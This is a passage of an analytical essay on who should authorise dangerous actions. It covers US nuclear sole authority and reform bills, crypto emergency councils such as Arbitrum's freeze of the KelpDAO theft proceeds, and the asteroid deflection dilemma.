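The strongest argument for a single decision-maker is speed. Wellerstein accepts that it carries weight for any country that might lose its weapons if it did not fire them promptly, and thinks it may apply especially well to India and Pakistan. He notes that Blair and William Perry, a former defense secretary, believe the United States could absorb an attack and retaliate later, which would remove the need to hurry. Even if they are wrong, the argument applies only when there is a deadline, so it does not support letting one person decide on a first strike in the third month of a war.

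Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. If two officials had to agree, an enemy might hope to kill one of them or count on them to disagree. In *Policy Roundtable*, by Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues, the political scientists Brendan Green and Rachel Whitlark add that consulting more people could reveal secret plans. Whitlark also fears that allies would trust American protection less and might then build their own nuclear weapons.

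Wellerstein answers that the United States has already accepted complications of this kind. Locks, codes and two-person rules all make a launch slightly less certain, and some commanders resisted the locks for that reason. Sole authority also has a weak point. When a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the authentication card in a pocket, and the FBI later found the card in a bin. President Bill Clinton reportedly misplaced the codes for months. The law provides a successor if the president dies, but an enemy could still try to delay an American response by attacking the president.

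Some people believe that only a single mind can be decisive enough for such a grave choice. Wellerstein traces the idea to Plato's comparison of the state to a ship, which needs one captain. He points out that Plato used it to argue for dictatorship, and that many states manage without a dictator. He says the large body of research on how groups decide is missing from the debate. Small groups may be prone to groupthink, while members of large ones may each leave the responsibility to somebody else. These risks are a reason to choose the size of the group carefully, but they do not show that one person with six minutes would choose better than two.

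The remaining argument, civilian control, was Truman's own. Presidents did restrain more warlike generals several times up to the 1960s. But Wellerstein observes that civilian control does not require a single civilian, since the rule could require the consent of two. He adds that if the public must rely on generals to disobey a reckless president, the military holds the veto, which is what Truman wanted to avoid. Some people think the present system is safe because an officer would step in, and Wellerstein asks why they do not make that veto official.

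Green also defends sole authority on grounds of legitimacy rather than speed. He argues that the president is best placed to give a nuclear decision legitimacy because he or she answers to the whole national electorate. An attorney general or a committee chair has no such mandate. This is a fair argument about who should be able to order a strike, but it is less persuasive about who should be able to stop one. The public also seems uneasy with sole authority. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with it.

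### Russia and Israel

Some other nuclear states appear to require more than one person to authorise a strike, although secrecy makes it hard to be sure. In Russia, as Wellerstein understood the system in 2019, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for authorising a strike, and at least two of them must do so. Outsiders do not know whether the president must be one of the two. If not, the other two could launch without the president, so the rule would both restrain the president and help Russia retaliate after losing him.

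In Israel the prime minister and the defence minister reportedly have to agree. Prime ministers have often held both posts, and in that case another minister takes the second role, so that one person cannot give both approvals.

Russia is the more useful comparison because its leaders would have about as little warning of an American attack as the American president would have of a Russian one. If the account that Russia requires a second official's approval is right, a short deadline does not force a country to rely on one person. But outsiders do not know how quickly that official would respond, or whether the official would dare to refuse the president who appointed them.

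### Proposals for another approver

Most American proposals would still let the president order nuclear retaliation alone, and would require other approvals only for first use. In most cases this answers the objection that getting several approvals takes too long, but not when an enemy seems about to strike.

In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that the US president should need the consent of a majority of a congressional committee before using nuclear weapons first. The committee would have included the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the committees on the armed services, foreign relations and atomic energy. Wellerstein likes that its members would be elected and that the US Constitution already gives Congress the power to declare war. But he doubts that a dozen or so politicians could agree in time, and he warns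 that trying to consult them might itself set off a crisis. He suspects that people who propose such schemes expect Congress never to say yes. Yet he also cites later critics who noted that Congress has often willingly supported presidents' wars, and that some of its members are more warlike than the president. These worries cannot both be right, because the first implies that the committee would in effect ban first use and the second that it would add little restraint.

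The best-known current proposal is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced several times, most recently in January 2025. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, quotes its two main clauses. One forbids spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The other defines a first strike as one made before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has hit the United States, its territories or its allies.

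The definition leaves unclear whether missiles still in flight would count as "a nuclear strike". If they did not, the bill would stop the president from launching on warning as well as from striking first. Whether the president needs Congress's approval would also depend on a report from two officials. Sirota sees a further benefit in the bill because it would give officers legal grounds to reject an order that came without proof of authorisation.

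Blair objects that the bill could prevent the president from acting if a country such as North Korea were clearly about to launch. If Congress did authorise nuclear use, the president could again decide alone, perhaps months later and in very different circumstances. Wellerstein has a similar worry that, under any rule that applies only to first use, a terrorist bomb or one missile that failed in mid-air might free the president to respond on any scale without a check. Knight-Boyle adds that presidents often fight without a declaration of war, and that the courts might not let Congress restrict a commander-in-chief's choice of weapons during a war.

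Other proposals put the extra approver inside the executive branch. Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First Strike Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman had proposed a similar plan in 2017, in which the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal, except when the country was under enemy attack.

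Blair considers the Betts-Waxman plan one of the strongest of its kind, partly because it would make it harder for hackers to fake a presidential order. The legal certificate is the weaker half of the plan, because military lawyers have already approved war plans that Blair estimates include hundreds of targets inside cities. He thinks the attorney general would approve strikes as a formality unless the government set much firmer guidelines beforehand. Wellerstein also doubts that checking an order's legality is the right way to prevent a rash strike.

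Knight-Boyle objected in 2025 that certification would require somebody to determine whether the country was under enemy attack, and that an argument over this could use up the time the exception was meant to save. She also objected that certification would in effect give unelected officials a veto over an elected president, which she regards as a constitutional and democratic problem.

She criticises the general idea of a two-person rule for the decision even more strongly, because its supporters rarely have a good answer to who the second person should be. The usual candidate is the defense secretary, who is unlikely to block the decision because the president appoints them. She thinks this is especially true of the current secretary, Pete Hegseth, whom she criticises for lack of experience and for sharing war plans over insecure channels. In a crisis, any second person might be dead, out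 of reach or in disagreement with the president, which could leave the United States unable to respond to an attack.

This last objection is very strong against a two-person rule for retaliation but much weaker against one for first use. If the president and the second official disagree about striking first, no weapons are launched and the country can still retaliate. Choosing the vice president, who is elected, could answer the complaint that the second person would be unelected. One proposal designates the next two people in the line of succession and lets the president decide alone if they cannot be reached. Loyalty is a harder problem, because most of the people who can be reached quickest owe their jobs to the president.

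Knight-Boyle criticizes sole authority but concludes that it may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons for as long as they exist, which she treats as a reason to get rid of them. Her argument depends on judging all the proposals together. A reader who considers first use and retaliation separately can accept her case for sole authority over retaliation but reject it for first use.

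### Congress and the war with Iran

The war with Iran in 2026 has made first use a practical question. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* lists threats by President Trump, who said on 7 April that "a whole civilization will die tonight" and on 8 June spoke of an "ultimate alternative". On 15 October Trump said he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran. More than 200 campaign groups were unwilling to rely on that statement, and two weeks later they asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorise their use. Slovic and McDermott (2026) had argued in May, in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, that Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

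In April a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had blocked Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has corroborated the story and that the White House called it false. The rumour spread widely even though the chairman has no formal power to veto an order.

On 23 June both houses of Congress passed a resolution directing Trump to end the war in Iran. Trump ignored it, and resolutions of this type do not have the force of law, Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. The House voted to limit the war for a third time in September, with seven Republicans in favour, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*. The Senate rejected a House measure that month by 49 votes to 50, and another in November by 48 to 51.

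None of these votes was about nuclear weapons, and a binding statute might constrain a president more than a resolution would. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has also disputed Congress's right to limit it by statute and has sometimes refused to comply. The article concludes that Congress would have to enforce its will by cutting off money, holding hearings or impeaching the president, all of which take far longer than a nuclear launch.

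The nuclear bills have made little progress. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, counted 26 co-sponsors for the Markey-Lieu bill in the House and seven in the Senate, but no hearings. Meanwhile, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), published in September, reported testimony by the under secretary Elbridge Colby that the Pentagon was increasing the nuclear options available to the president.

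Congress holds none of the codes that release a nuclear weapon, so a law requiring its consent would work only if officials refused to pass on an order that lacked it. The internet's root key ceremony does not have this weakness, because the module will not sign without the cryptographic officers' keys. A second official would have a firmer veto than Congress if the command centre needed that person's code to prepare a valid order. Blair suggests that Congress could withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the Pentagon adds more people to the procedure. Otherwise the change would have to come from the White House, and Knight-Boyle thinks that no president is likely to give up the power and that a successor could easily take it back.

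## The case for different rules for stopping, starting and changing

People who want several approvers and people who want a single decision-maker mostly argue about one number, the approvals required for any action. An intermediate view sets different numbers for different actions, depending on what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. In its simplest version, one person may pause a system, several must agree to start or restart it, and changing the rules requires wide agreement followed by a timelock.

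The argument depends on the cost of a mistaken stop. Suppose that a needless pause costs C, that failing to pause costs L if the danger is real, and that the person watching puts the probability of danger at q. Pausing is the better choice when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, or in other words when

q > C / (C + L).

If a needless pause costs $1 million and the harm would cost $99 million, pausing is worthwhile once the suspected chance of harm exceeds 1%. Waiting for several people to suspect harm would waste time, so one person should be enough to order a pause. If a needless pause costs as much as the harm, the suspected chance has to exceed 50%, and the argument for easy stops no longer holds.

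Changing the rules calls for both wide agreement and a timelock, because whoever can change them can remove every other protection.

### Stops that one person can make

If anyone can stop a system, the most nervous person decides, just as when everyone has a veto. Suppose twelve people can each halt a system, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so needlessly in any month. The chance of at least one needless halt is 11% a month and 76% over a year. If two of the twelve had to agree, the chance would be about 0.6% a month.

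Requiring a second person also makes it more likely that nobody stops a real emergency, especially when few people are watching. If each person has a 50% chance of spotting the danger in time, fewer than two of the twelve will spot it in about one emergency in 300. With only three people on a night shift, a one-person stop fails 12.5% of the time and a two-person stop fails 50% of the time. The added risk of requiring a second signature is therefore acceptable only in a large group.

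Someone can also misuse a stop deliberately. An insider who can halt a payment network could demand money to leave it running. The threat is worse if the insider can repeat the stop, as a pilot could with the Germanwings door lock. A safer design would let one person pause the system once, for a fixed period, and require several people to extend the pause.

Limiting how much one person can stop also helps. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *Digital Failures Cross Borders, Who Has the Authority To Intervene?* warns that a universal kill switch could itself become a systemic risk. It recommends that organisations sharing a supplier agree in advance who can isolate a faulty function without disabling unrelated services, and that they practise doing so together.

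### Emergency councils

An emergency council is a small group that can act immediately and must account for its actions afterwards. Cryptocurrency networks have some of the best-documented examples, because they publish their rules and record their transactions in public. Many of these networks are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which holders of a digital token vote on how to run the system.

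ENS DAO, which runs a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, has an eight-member council that can cancel proposals but cannot make or amend them. Any four members can cancel a malicious proposal, a power meant to protect a treasury that is large compared with the number of people who vote. The council might also block honest proposals, perhaps including one to abolish it, so ENS DAO gave its power an expiry date. Since 24 July 2026, the rules have allowed anyone to switch that power off permanently.

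Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, has a Security Council with far broader powers. Token holders elect its twelve members, replacing half of them each year. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out three main ways to change the network's software.

| Route | Who must agree | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency action by the council | 9 of 12 members | None |
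| Routine action by the council | 9 of 12 members | About 18 days after approval |
| Constitutional vote | A majority of votes cast, with a minimum turnout | Usually 42 days from the first poll |

The waits give users who object time to withdraw their money. Routine actions once needed only seven signatures, according to *Security Council AIP*, ChainSecurity's audit of the change to nine. They now need nine, as emergency actions do, so the council's two powers differ only in the delay. Four members can block the council by refusing or being absent, so the constitution advises against electing more than three members linked to the same organisation.

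Nine council members can bypass the 42-day wait that protects users from hasty token holders by declaring an emergency. The arrangement can be no safer than its fastest route, and attackers will look for that route. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that the thieves who took about $285 million from the Drift exchange on 1 April 2026 went through its security council, which had no timelock.

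To guard against abuse, Arbitrum's constitution lets the council use its emergency power only in a "true security emergency" and requires it to publish a full report afterwards. Token holders can remove a member if five-sixths of the votes cast are in favour and turnout is high enough, or abolish the council's powers by a constitutional vote. But the constitution does not require token holders to ratify an emergency action.

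### The KelpDAO theft and the Arbitrum freeze

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency, uses them to earn a return and gives depositors a tradable token called rsETH. It used a bridge to move rsETH between blockchains. The bridge was supposed to release tokens on one blockchain only after someone had destroyed the same number on another. It relied on a single verifier to confirm that the tokens had been destroyed.

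On 18 April 2026 attackers got a false message past the verifier for KelpDAO's bridge, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that LayerZero, which supplied the bridge's messaging system, suspected North Korean hackers and criticised KelpDAO for using only one verifier. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default setting.

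The attackers deposited most of the tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed real ether against them. About 30,766 ether from the theft, worth $71 million, was in an account on Arbitrum One. Only the attackers had the private key to that account, so Arbitrum's council had to find a way to move the money without it.

Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council replaced the Ethereum contract that passes messages to Arbitrum with a version that could impersonate the sender of a transaction. The council then sent the ether, in the attackers' name, to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it, and restored the original contract. All the steps took effect together, and Arbitrum said that no other user was affected.

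Nine of the twelve members approved the action, after what one of them, Griff Green, called "countless hours of debates". Nine is the number of approvals the rules require, though Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) treats it as a sign of division. Law enforcement had given the council information about the attackers' identities.

The council froze the funds at 11:26 pm US Eastern time on 20 April (03:26 UTC on 21 April), two to three days after the theft. Its forum post gives the date as 21 April Eastern time, but this must be a slip, because The Block published its story about the freeze at 12:26 am Eastern time that day. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* has the correct date. Someone replying to the council's post suggested that the system had worked well if the response took hours, but that Arbitrum should reconsider its monitoring or the council's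 threshold if it took days.

Another reply, by Robby Greenfield of tokedex.org, contrasted the council with Aave, whose token holders could not change its risk settings quickly enough to contain the damage. Greenfield put the value exposed at about $8 billion. In this comparison, Aave is too slow in an emergency but no small group can take it over, while Arbitrum can act quickly but gives nine people almost unlimited power.

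The contrast is real, but when Greenfield says that the council froze the money "within hours", he overstates how much speed explains the result. The attackers had borrowed more than $200 million from Aave before anyone could freeze its markets, so a council that needed two days would also have been too late to stop that borrowing. Arbitrum's council succeeded partly because the ether was still on Arbitrum when it acted.

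A full vote would almost certainly have been too slow. The Thai news report *ความหวังริบหรี่!! แฮกเกอร์ Kelp DAO ฟอกเงินเถื่อน 220 ล้านดอลลาร์ เขย่าความเชื่อมั่นระบบความปลอดภัย DeFi* (MGR Online, 2026) says that the attackers laundered nearly all the remaining $220 million or so in six weeks, about as long as the shortest constitutional vote takes.

The main objection is that the council could do the same to anybody. Removing the impersonation function afterwards offers little protection, because nine members can restore it whenever they like. The power itself is broad, although one supporter on the forum praised the council for using it narrowly. Travers Smith points out that investigators could trace stolen money to the wrong account, and its innocent owner might then have a claim against the council. It adds that many users may not have known that the power existed.

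The freeze also stretched the constitution's idea of an emergency. The constitution's example is a critical vulnerability that threatens one of Arbitrum's own networks, but the attackers had exploited KelpDAO's bridge. Several supporters of the freeze still asked the council to publish criteria for using the power again.

Although everyone called it a freeze, the council had rewritten software, impersonated an account holder and moved money. A council like ENS DAO's, which can only cancel proposals, could not have done any of these things. Limiting a council to stopping things makes it safer, but would have left it unable to help KelpDAO's victims. A rule that makes stopping easy also has to define a stop by what the approvers can do. Otherwise, they could use the easier approval route for almost anything by calling it a freeze.

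### What happened to the money

Nine people could freeze the ether in one transaction, but releasing it required a constitutional vote. On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked token holders to use the ether to help restore the value behind rsETH. They expected the process to take about 49 days, which some voters complained was too long for people with loans on Aave.

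Under the proposal, Aave Labs would also cover the council members' legal costs and liabilities over the freeze, without a cap, unless they had committed fraud or wilful misconduct. Few people would serve on a council that exposed them to ruinous lawsuits. But if members come to expect this protection from whoever benefits from a freeze, they have less reason to be careful about ordering one.

Unchained reports that families holding more than $877 million in unpaid court judgments against North Korea then claimed the ether, arguing that it was now North Korean property. On 1 May their lawyers served a restraining notice that stopped the DAO from moving it. Aave replied that thieves do not own what they steal. Bitcoinist's *Ethereum Freeze Battle Intensifies As Aave Seeks Restraining Notice Lift* (2026) reports that Aave asked the court to lift the notice or make the law firm post a $300 million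 bond.

The court allowed a temporary arrangement. In a later post on the same proposal, the Arbitrum Foundation told voters that they could send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave's company, but that the restraining notice would still apply to it there. L2BEAT's governance team, which voted in favour, insisted that the court had not forced the DAO to do this. Another voter called for a standing policy on assets frozen by the council.

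Voters approved the transfer. On 1 June MGR Online reported that a hearing on who owned the ether had not yet been held. By then other companies had provided replacement collateral for rsETH, and Aave had said its markets were back to normal, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*.

The vote was a weak form of ratification because token holders voted only on where the money should go, not on whether the council had been right to take it. Someone who thought the freeze was an abuse had no good way to say so, since nobody wanted to return the ether to the thieves.

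The council used the same power again at 00:08 UTC on 30 October to move about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens after hackers robbed the Binance exchange. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that voting on their return was due to end on 4 December, and that an injunction from a court in Abu Dhabi might delay delivery. Binance, too, promised to cover the council's legal costs. It had already promised to compensate its customers, so the assets might refill its own reserves.

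### Action agreed in advance

A group can avoid a rushed decision by agreeing beforehand that a defined event will trigger a particular action. Eurasia Review suggests asking how fast the decision must be, what is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and whether people can check it against a fixed standard. A routine settings change that staff can easily undo is a good candidate for such a trigger. A decision that affects financial settlement or the safety of a transport system usually needs a person's judgement at the time.

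An attacker can abuse this kind of arrangement by faking the trigger. KelpDAO's bridge, for example, released tokens whenever the verifier confirmed a message, and Aave's software then automatically lent money against those tokens. Protos notes that Aave later reported its contracts had worked as designed. That was part of the problem, because no human had to approve either step.

Several independent verifiers would have made the trigger harder to fake. The group could also limit what the trigger sets off. If the bridge could have released only a small amount each day without further approval, the loss from a false message would have been far smaller, and people would have had time to notice.

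A trigger can also go out of date. Agreements of this kind, like the nuclear standing orders that President Johnson cut back in 1968, should expire unless people who know the current situation renew them.

### Fallback

In *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018) propose requiring two more people to approve American nuclear orders, with a fallback for when nobody can reach them. The president would still choose the attack, but the Pentagon's command centre would carry it out only if the two officials first in line to succeed the president both agreed. These are normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives. This would apply to retaliation as well as first strikes.

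The two officials would judge whether the president was fit to give the order and whether the attack was lawful. Gronlund and colleagues doubt that anyone in the command centre currently has the job of checking its legality. They chose officials from the line of succession partly because the president cannot dismiss the first three, who are all elected. The third is the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the rest are cabinet members, whom the president can fire.

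The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the presidential line of succession, so that the command centre can quickly find a successor if the president dies. Gronlund and colleagues argue that if the government trusts this system to transfer the power to launch, it should also trust it to bring two more people into the decision. They think this should be possible even with less than ten minutes to decide.

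If the command centre could reach only the vice president or only the Speaker, that person's consent would be enough. If it could reach neither, the president could decide alone. An enemy therefore could not prevent retaliation by killing both officials. Wellerstein also thinks a fallback to one person might remove the incentive to attack the approvers.

But a president who expected a veto would gain from making the approvers unreachable. Suppose the command centre has a 90% chance of reaching each of the two officials, independently of the other. The president then needs two consents 81% of the time, one consent 18% of the time and none 1% of the time. These figures hold only if the president does not influence whether the officials can be reached. A president who waited until both were out of contact, or told staff to stop trying to reach them, could be almost certain of needing no consent.

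Gronlund and colleagues do not fix how long the command centre must keep trying to reach the approvers, and the officers there are the president's subordinates. Approvers may also be tempted to make themselves unreachable. A vice president who did not want to approve a strike but did not dare to veto it could leave the call unanswered, and the fallback would treat that as permission.

The 2018 proposal limits this danger because its fallback is expected to be used in only two situations, a massive surprise attack by Russia and a warning that Russian missiles are on their way. Gronlund (2025), in *Memorandum for the President*, recommends the same two approvers but describes the fallback more loosely, saying the procedure could revert to the president alone if "for some reason" nobody could reach them. Under that wording, a president could order a first strike alone while the approvers were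 out of contact.

The safest fix is to rule out any fallback for first use, so that an unanswered call counts as a refusal. The United States could still retaliate if attacked. Another option is to replace a missing official with the next person in the line of succession. This would work well if only one were missing, because the president cannot dismiss the president pro tempore either. If both were missing, the secretary of state would become one of the approvers, and a president who had made the elected officials unreachable would be seeking consent from a cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss.

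### When stopping does the damage

In some systems a halt is what users fear, whereas the case for easy stops assumes that stopping does little harm. Within two days of the KelpDAO theft, Aave's deposits had fallen by more than $8 billion and borrowers were using all the money in some of its lending pools. Although no one had ordered a stop, the remaining depositors could not withdraw from those pools, which Protos reports left billions of dollars effectively frozen.

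Freezing stolen money can also hurt its rightful owners. In its court filing, Aave argued that victims who had pledged the frozen assets as security for other loans might be unable to meet their obligations. Aave had an interest in getting the ether released, but some voters shared the concern. Curia wrote in *Curia Delegate Communication Thread* that it supported the release partly because each extra day left users with unresolved losses.

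Arbitrum's Security Council has twice used its emergency power to prevent a halt. Its *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) explains that in September 2024 the council fixed flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions. According to a later council post, in May 2026 it dealt with a flaw that would have let anyone block constitutional proposals from taking effect.

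The May flaw in effect accidentally let a single person stop token holders from changing the rules. They would have lost that power, including their power to curb the council, until the council restored it. The delay on this stop protected users, because any message exploiting the flaw would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, and the council fixed the flaw less than three days after learning of it.

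The American aviation shutdown of 13 November 2026 shows the value of keeping a stop narrow. Excessive connection attempts had destabilised a network that carried communications and radar data. Eurasia Review reports that the Federal Aviation Administration stabilised it by blocking the two locations that might have been the source. Shutting down the whole network would have made the disruption worse.

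In other systems, such as the signing of the internet's root keys or a long-running solar geoengineering programme, the danger comes from stopping for too long. No single person should be able to halt either for long, although one person might safely delay a signing ceremony by a day or a particle flight by a week.

A pause usually does more harm the longer it lasts, so extending it should require more people's approval. A lending service might let one employee pause it for an hour, require three to extend the pause to a day, and then resume automatically unless its users voted to keep it paused. This works where the system is normally safe to run. It would not have worked for the stolen ether, because the thieves would have regained access to the money when the freeze automatically ended.

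## The case for removing the dangerous power or the deadline

Approval rules rest on the assumptions that somebody has to hold the dangerous power and may have to use it in a hurry. Supporters of the remaining position dispute both. They think approval rules treat a symptom, and would prefer that nobody held the power or, failing that, that nobody had to decide within minutes. Asteroid deflection is the best test of removing the power, because the most dangerous equipment does not yet exist, and nuclear forces are the best test of removing the deadline.

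### The deflection dilemma

Deflecting an asteroid means changing its speed slightly, long before impact, so that it misses the Earth. In September 2022 NASA crashed DART, a spacecraft weighing about 600 kilograms, into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 32 minutes. Deflecting a large asteroid might take several nuclear explosions above its surface, one after another, because a single push that changed its speed by more than about one metre per second could break it apart.

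The skills needed to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also let someone steer a harmless one into it. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) used this "deflection dilemma" to argue against building the equipment in advance. They estimated that an impact big enough to wreck global civilisation happens about once in 500,000 years, which is about a 1 in 5,000 chance in any one century. It would take an asteroid roughly 1.5 kilometres across and might kill 1.5 billion people, mostly through hunger and disease. They wrote that the annual probability of a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician causing such an impact was "unknown but probably much higher".

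Sagan and Ostro's argument assumes, among other things, that anyone able to turn an asteroid away from the Earth could also, with more effort, turn one towards it. They accepted that this was harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

Misuse would also require a suitable asteroid. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide that crossed the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it. One of the best candidates, 1991 OA, would need about 60 megatons of explosives in 2070, slightly more than the largest bomb ever tested. But Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 2,000 such asteroids, so a complete catalogue would offer a candidate roughly every five years.

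They also assumed that no system of control would be reliable enough. They considered giving the technology to many nations, so that each could counter misuse by another, and restricting it to the United Nations, but found both ideas "wildly unrealistic". Instead, they proposed searching for asteroids and building nothing until the search found one on a collision course. Since they expected many decades of warning, they thought almost nothing would be lost by waiting.

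Later surveys have strengthened part of this case. *Planetary Defence*, a chapter on asteroid policy, estimates that well over 90% of kilometre-wide near-Earth asteroids have been found, and none of the known ones has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. If only a tenth remain undiscovered, the natural risk from large asteroids falls to about 1 in 50,000 a century. An annual chance of misuse of one in five million would then match it. That is a very small chance, but nobody can show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

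The comparison leaves out smaller asteroids, which are the better reason to have some means of deflection. An asteroid wider than 140 metres could devastate a region, and one hits Earth about once in 30,000 years, which is a 1 in 300 chance per century. Johnson (2025), in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*, reports that astronomers had found only about 42% of these asteroids by mid-2023. A spacecraft like DART might deflect many of them without nuclear explosives, so a government could build such spacecraft and still refuse to build a nuclear system.

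### Whether anyone would use an asteroid as a weapon

*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, published by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, is the fullest reply to Sagan and Ostro. An asteroid is a poor weapon for a state at war. It cannot spare allies or leave territory worth capturing, the attacker can use it only once, and everyone can see it coming. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, which is very fast for an asteroid, it would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to the Earth, and by then the dispute that prompted the attack might be over.

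Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one. A defender can push the asteroid almost anywhere as long as it misses, whereas an attacker has to hit one small planet and may need to correct the course repeatedly. If the defender then pushes it off course, the attacker has to start over. Founders Pledge adds that anyone who wanted to kill indiscriminately could do it more cheaply with a contagious biological weapon.

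These points refute the idea that ordinary military rivalry would lead to asteroid attacks, but Sagan and Ostro did not rely on that idea. They were worried about "the indiscriminate murder of multitudes", and the relevant argument against this is the one about cheaper weapons. It is convincing for a terrorist group, which would need a space programme to move an asteroid. It is less convincing for a dictator who already has rockets and nuclear weapons, because a few warheads could do far more damage by diverting an asteroid than they could on their own.

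The argument about aiming weakens the assumption that the two skills are nearly the same, but Founders Pledge does not quantify the difference. The argument that an asteroid could be pushed back is weaker still, since someone other than the attacker must have the equipment and be watching. In Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf points out that surveys look for new asteroids and do not routinely check whether the roughly 30,000 known ones have changed course. A defence that depends on several states having the technology is also close to the arrangement Sagan and Ostro dismissed.

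None of this addresses the risk of an accident. Scharf notes that a small error could move an impact to a place people had thought safe. Mining companies might also want to bring asteroids closer to Earth, which would give them many more chances to make such a mistake.

The danger from deliberate use may grow if people settle elsewhere in the solar system. A government on Mars could bombard the Earth without ruining its own climate. Founders Pledge accepts that the risk might then rise, but expects a society that advanced to have better weapons.

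The reply therefore makes the dilemma much less alarming, but it does not show that anyone should build a nuclear deflection system now. If both misuse and a large natural impact are very unlikely, the decision depends on whether waiting is as safe as Sagan and Ostro believed.

### How warning time changes the problem

An early push can be tiny because the asteroid has years to drift off its old path. As a rough guide, the change in speed needed to shift an asteroid by one Earth radius is

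Δv ≈ R / t,

where R is 6,400 kilometres and t is the time left before impact. Ten years ahead, it is about two centimetres per second. Six months ahead, it is 40 centimetres per second, and at about ten weeks it reaches the one metre per second that might break the asteroid apart. Real orbits can magnify an early push, which makes acting early even more valuable.

This formula also gives the extra push needed if governments consult first. Suppose that they take six months to agree and that a spacecraft is already in position. If they start talks 20 years before impact, the delay means that the push has to be only about 3% stronger. If they start nine months before, it has to be three times as strong, so waiting for joint approval could be fatal.

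With decades of warning, governments can also reconsider a refusal, but they must approve a deflection well before the impact. The journalist Bryan Walsh, whom Johnson quotes, expects a deflection to take a decade or more to plan and complete. Thirty years' notice would then leave about 20 years for debate, while 12 years' notice would leave about two.

The approvers might also have to decide before they knew whether the asteroid would hit. According to *Planetary Defence*, astronomers can often be certain of an impact only weeks or months ahead, although a dedicated effort to track the asteroid could add years of warning. Sometimes there is almost no warning. In July 2019 astronomers spotted an asteroid between 57 and 130 metres wide just a day before it passed within 65,000 kilometres of the Earth. If it had been on course to hit, no approval rule would have mattered, because there was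 nothing to launch and officials could only have tried to evacuate people.

The best way to remove the deadline is therefore to find asteroids earlier. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for this purpose, in autumn 2027. A fuller catalogue would also help anyone looking for an asteroid to misuse, but the telescope would not give them the means to move one.

### Who can authorise a deflection

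No international body has the job of deciding whether to deflect an asteroid. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, suggest that who decides could affect the outcome more than the choice of mission.

A United Nations initiative in 2013 led to two advisory bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observatories and other institutions that track asteroids and warn governments about them. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to recommend how to respond. Johnson stresses that SMPAG membership is voluntary, its recommendations bind nobody and it normally meets for only a few days twice a year.

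Both bodies recently dealt with a real case. Astronomers reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and a month later they estimated a 1.3% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. This was above the 1% threshold for an international warning, and on 29 January 2025 the UN formally notified its member states of a possible asteroid impact for the first time, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* gives SMPAG's own threshold for becoming active as an impact chance above 1% and a size above 50 metres. In early February, SMPAG decided that it was too soon to recommend any missions.

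The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1%. By 24 February 2025 it had fallen to 0.004% (IAWN, *Final Notification*, 2025). A small chance of hitting the Moon remained until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. Those observations rule out an impact on either body for at least a hundred years, according to Farnocchia (2026), *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

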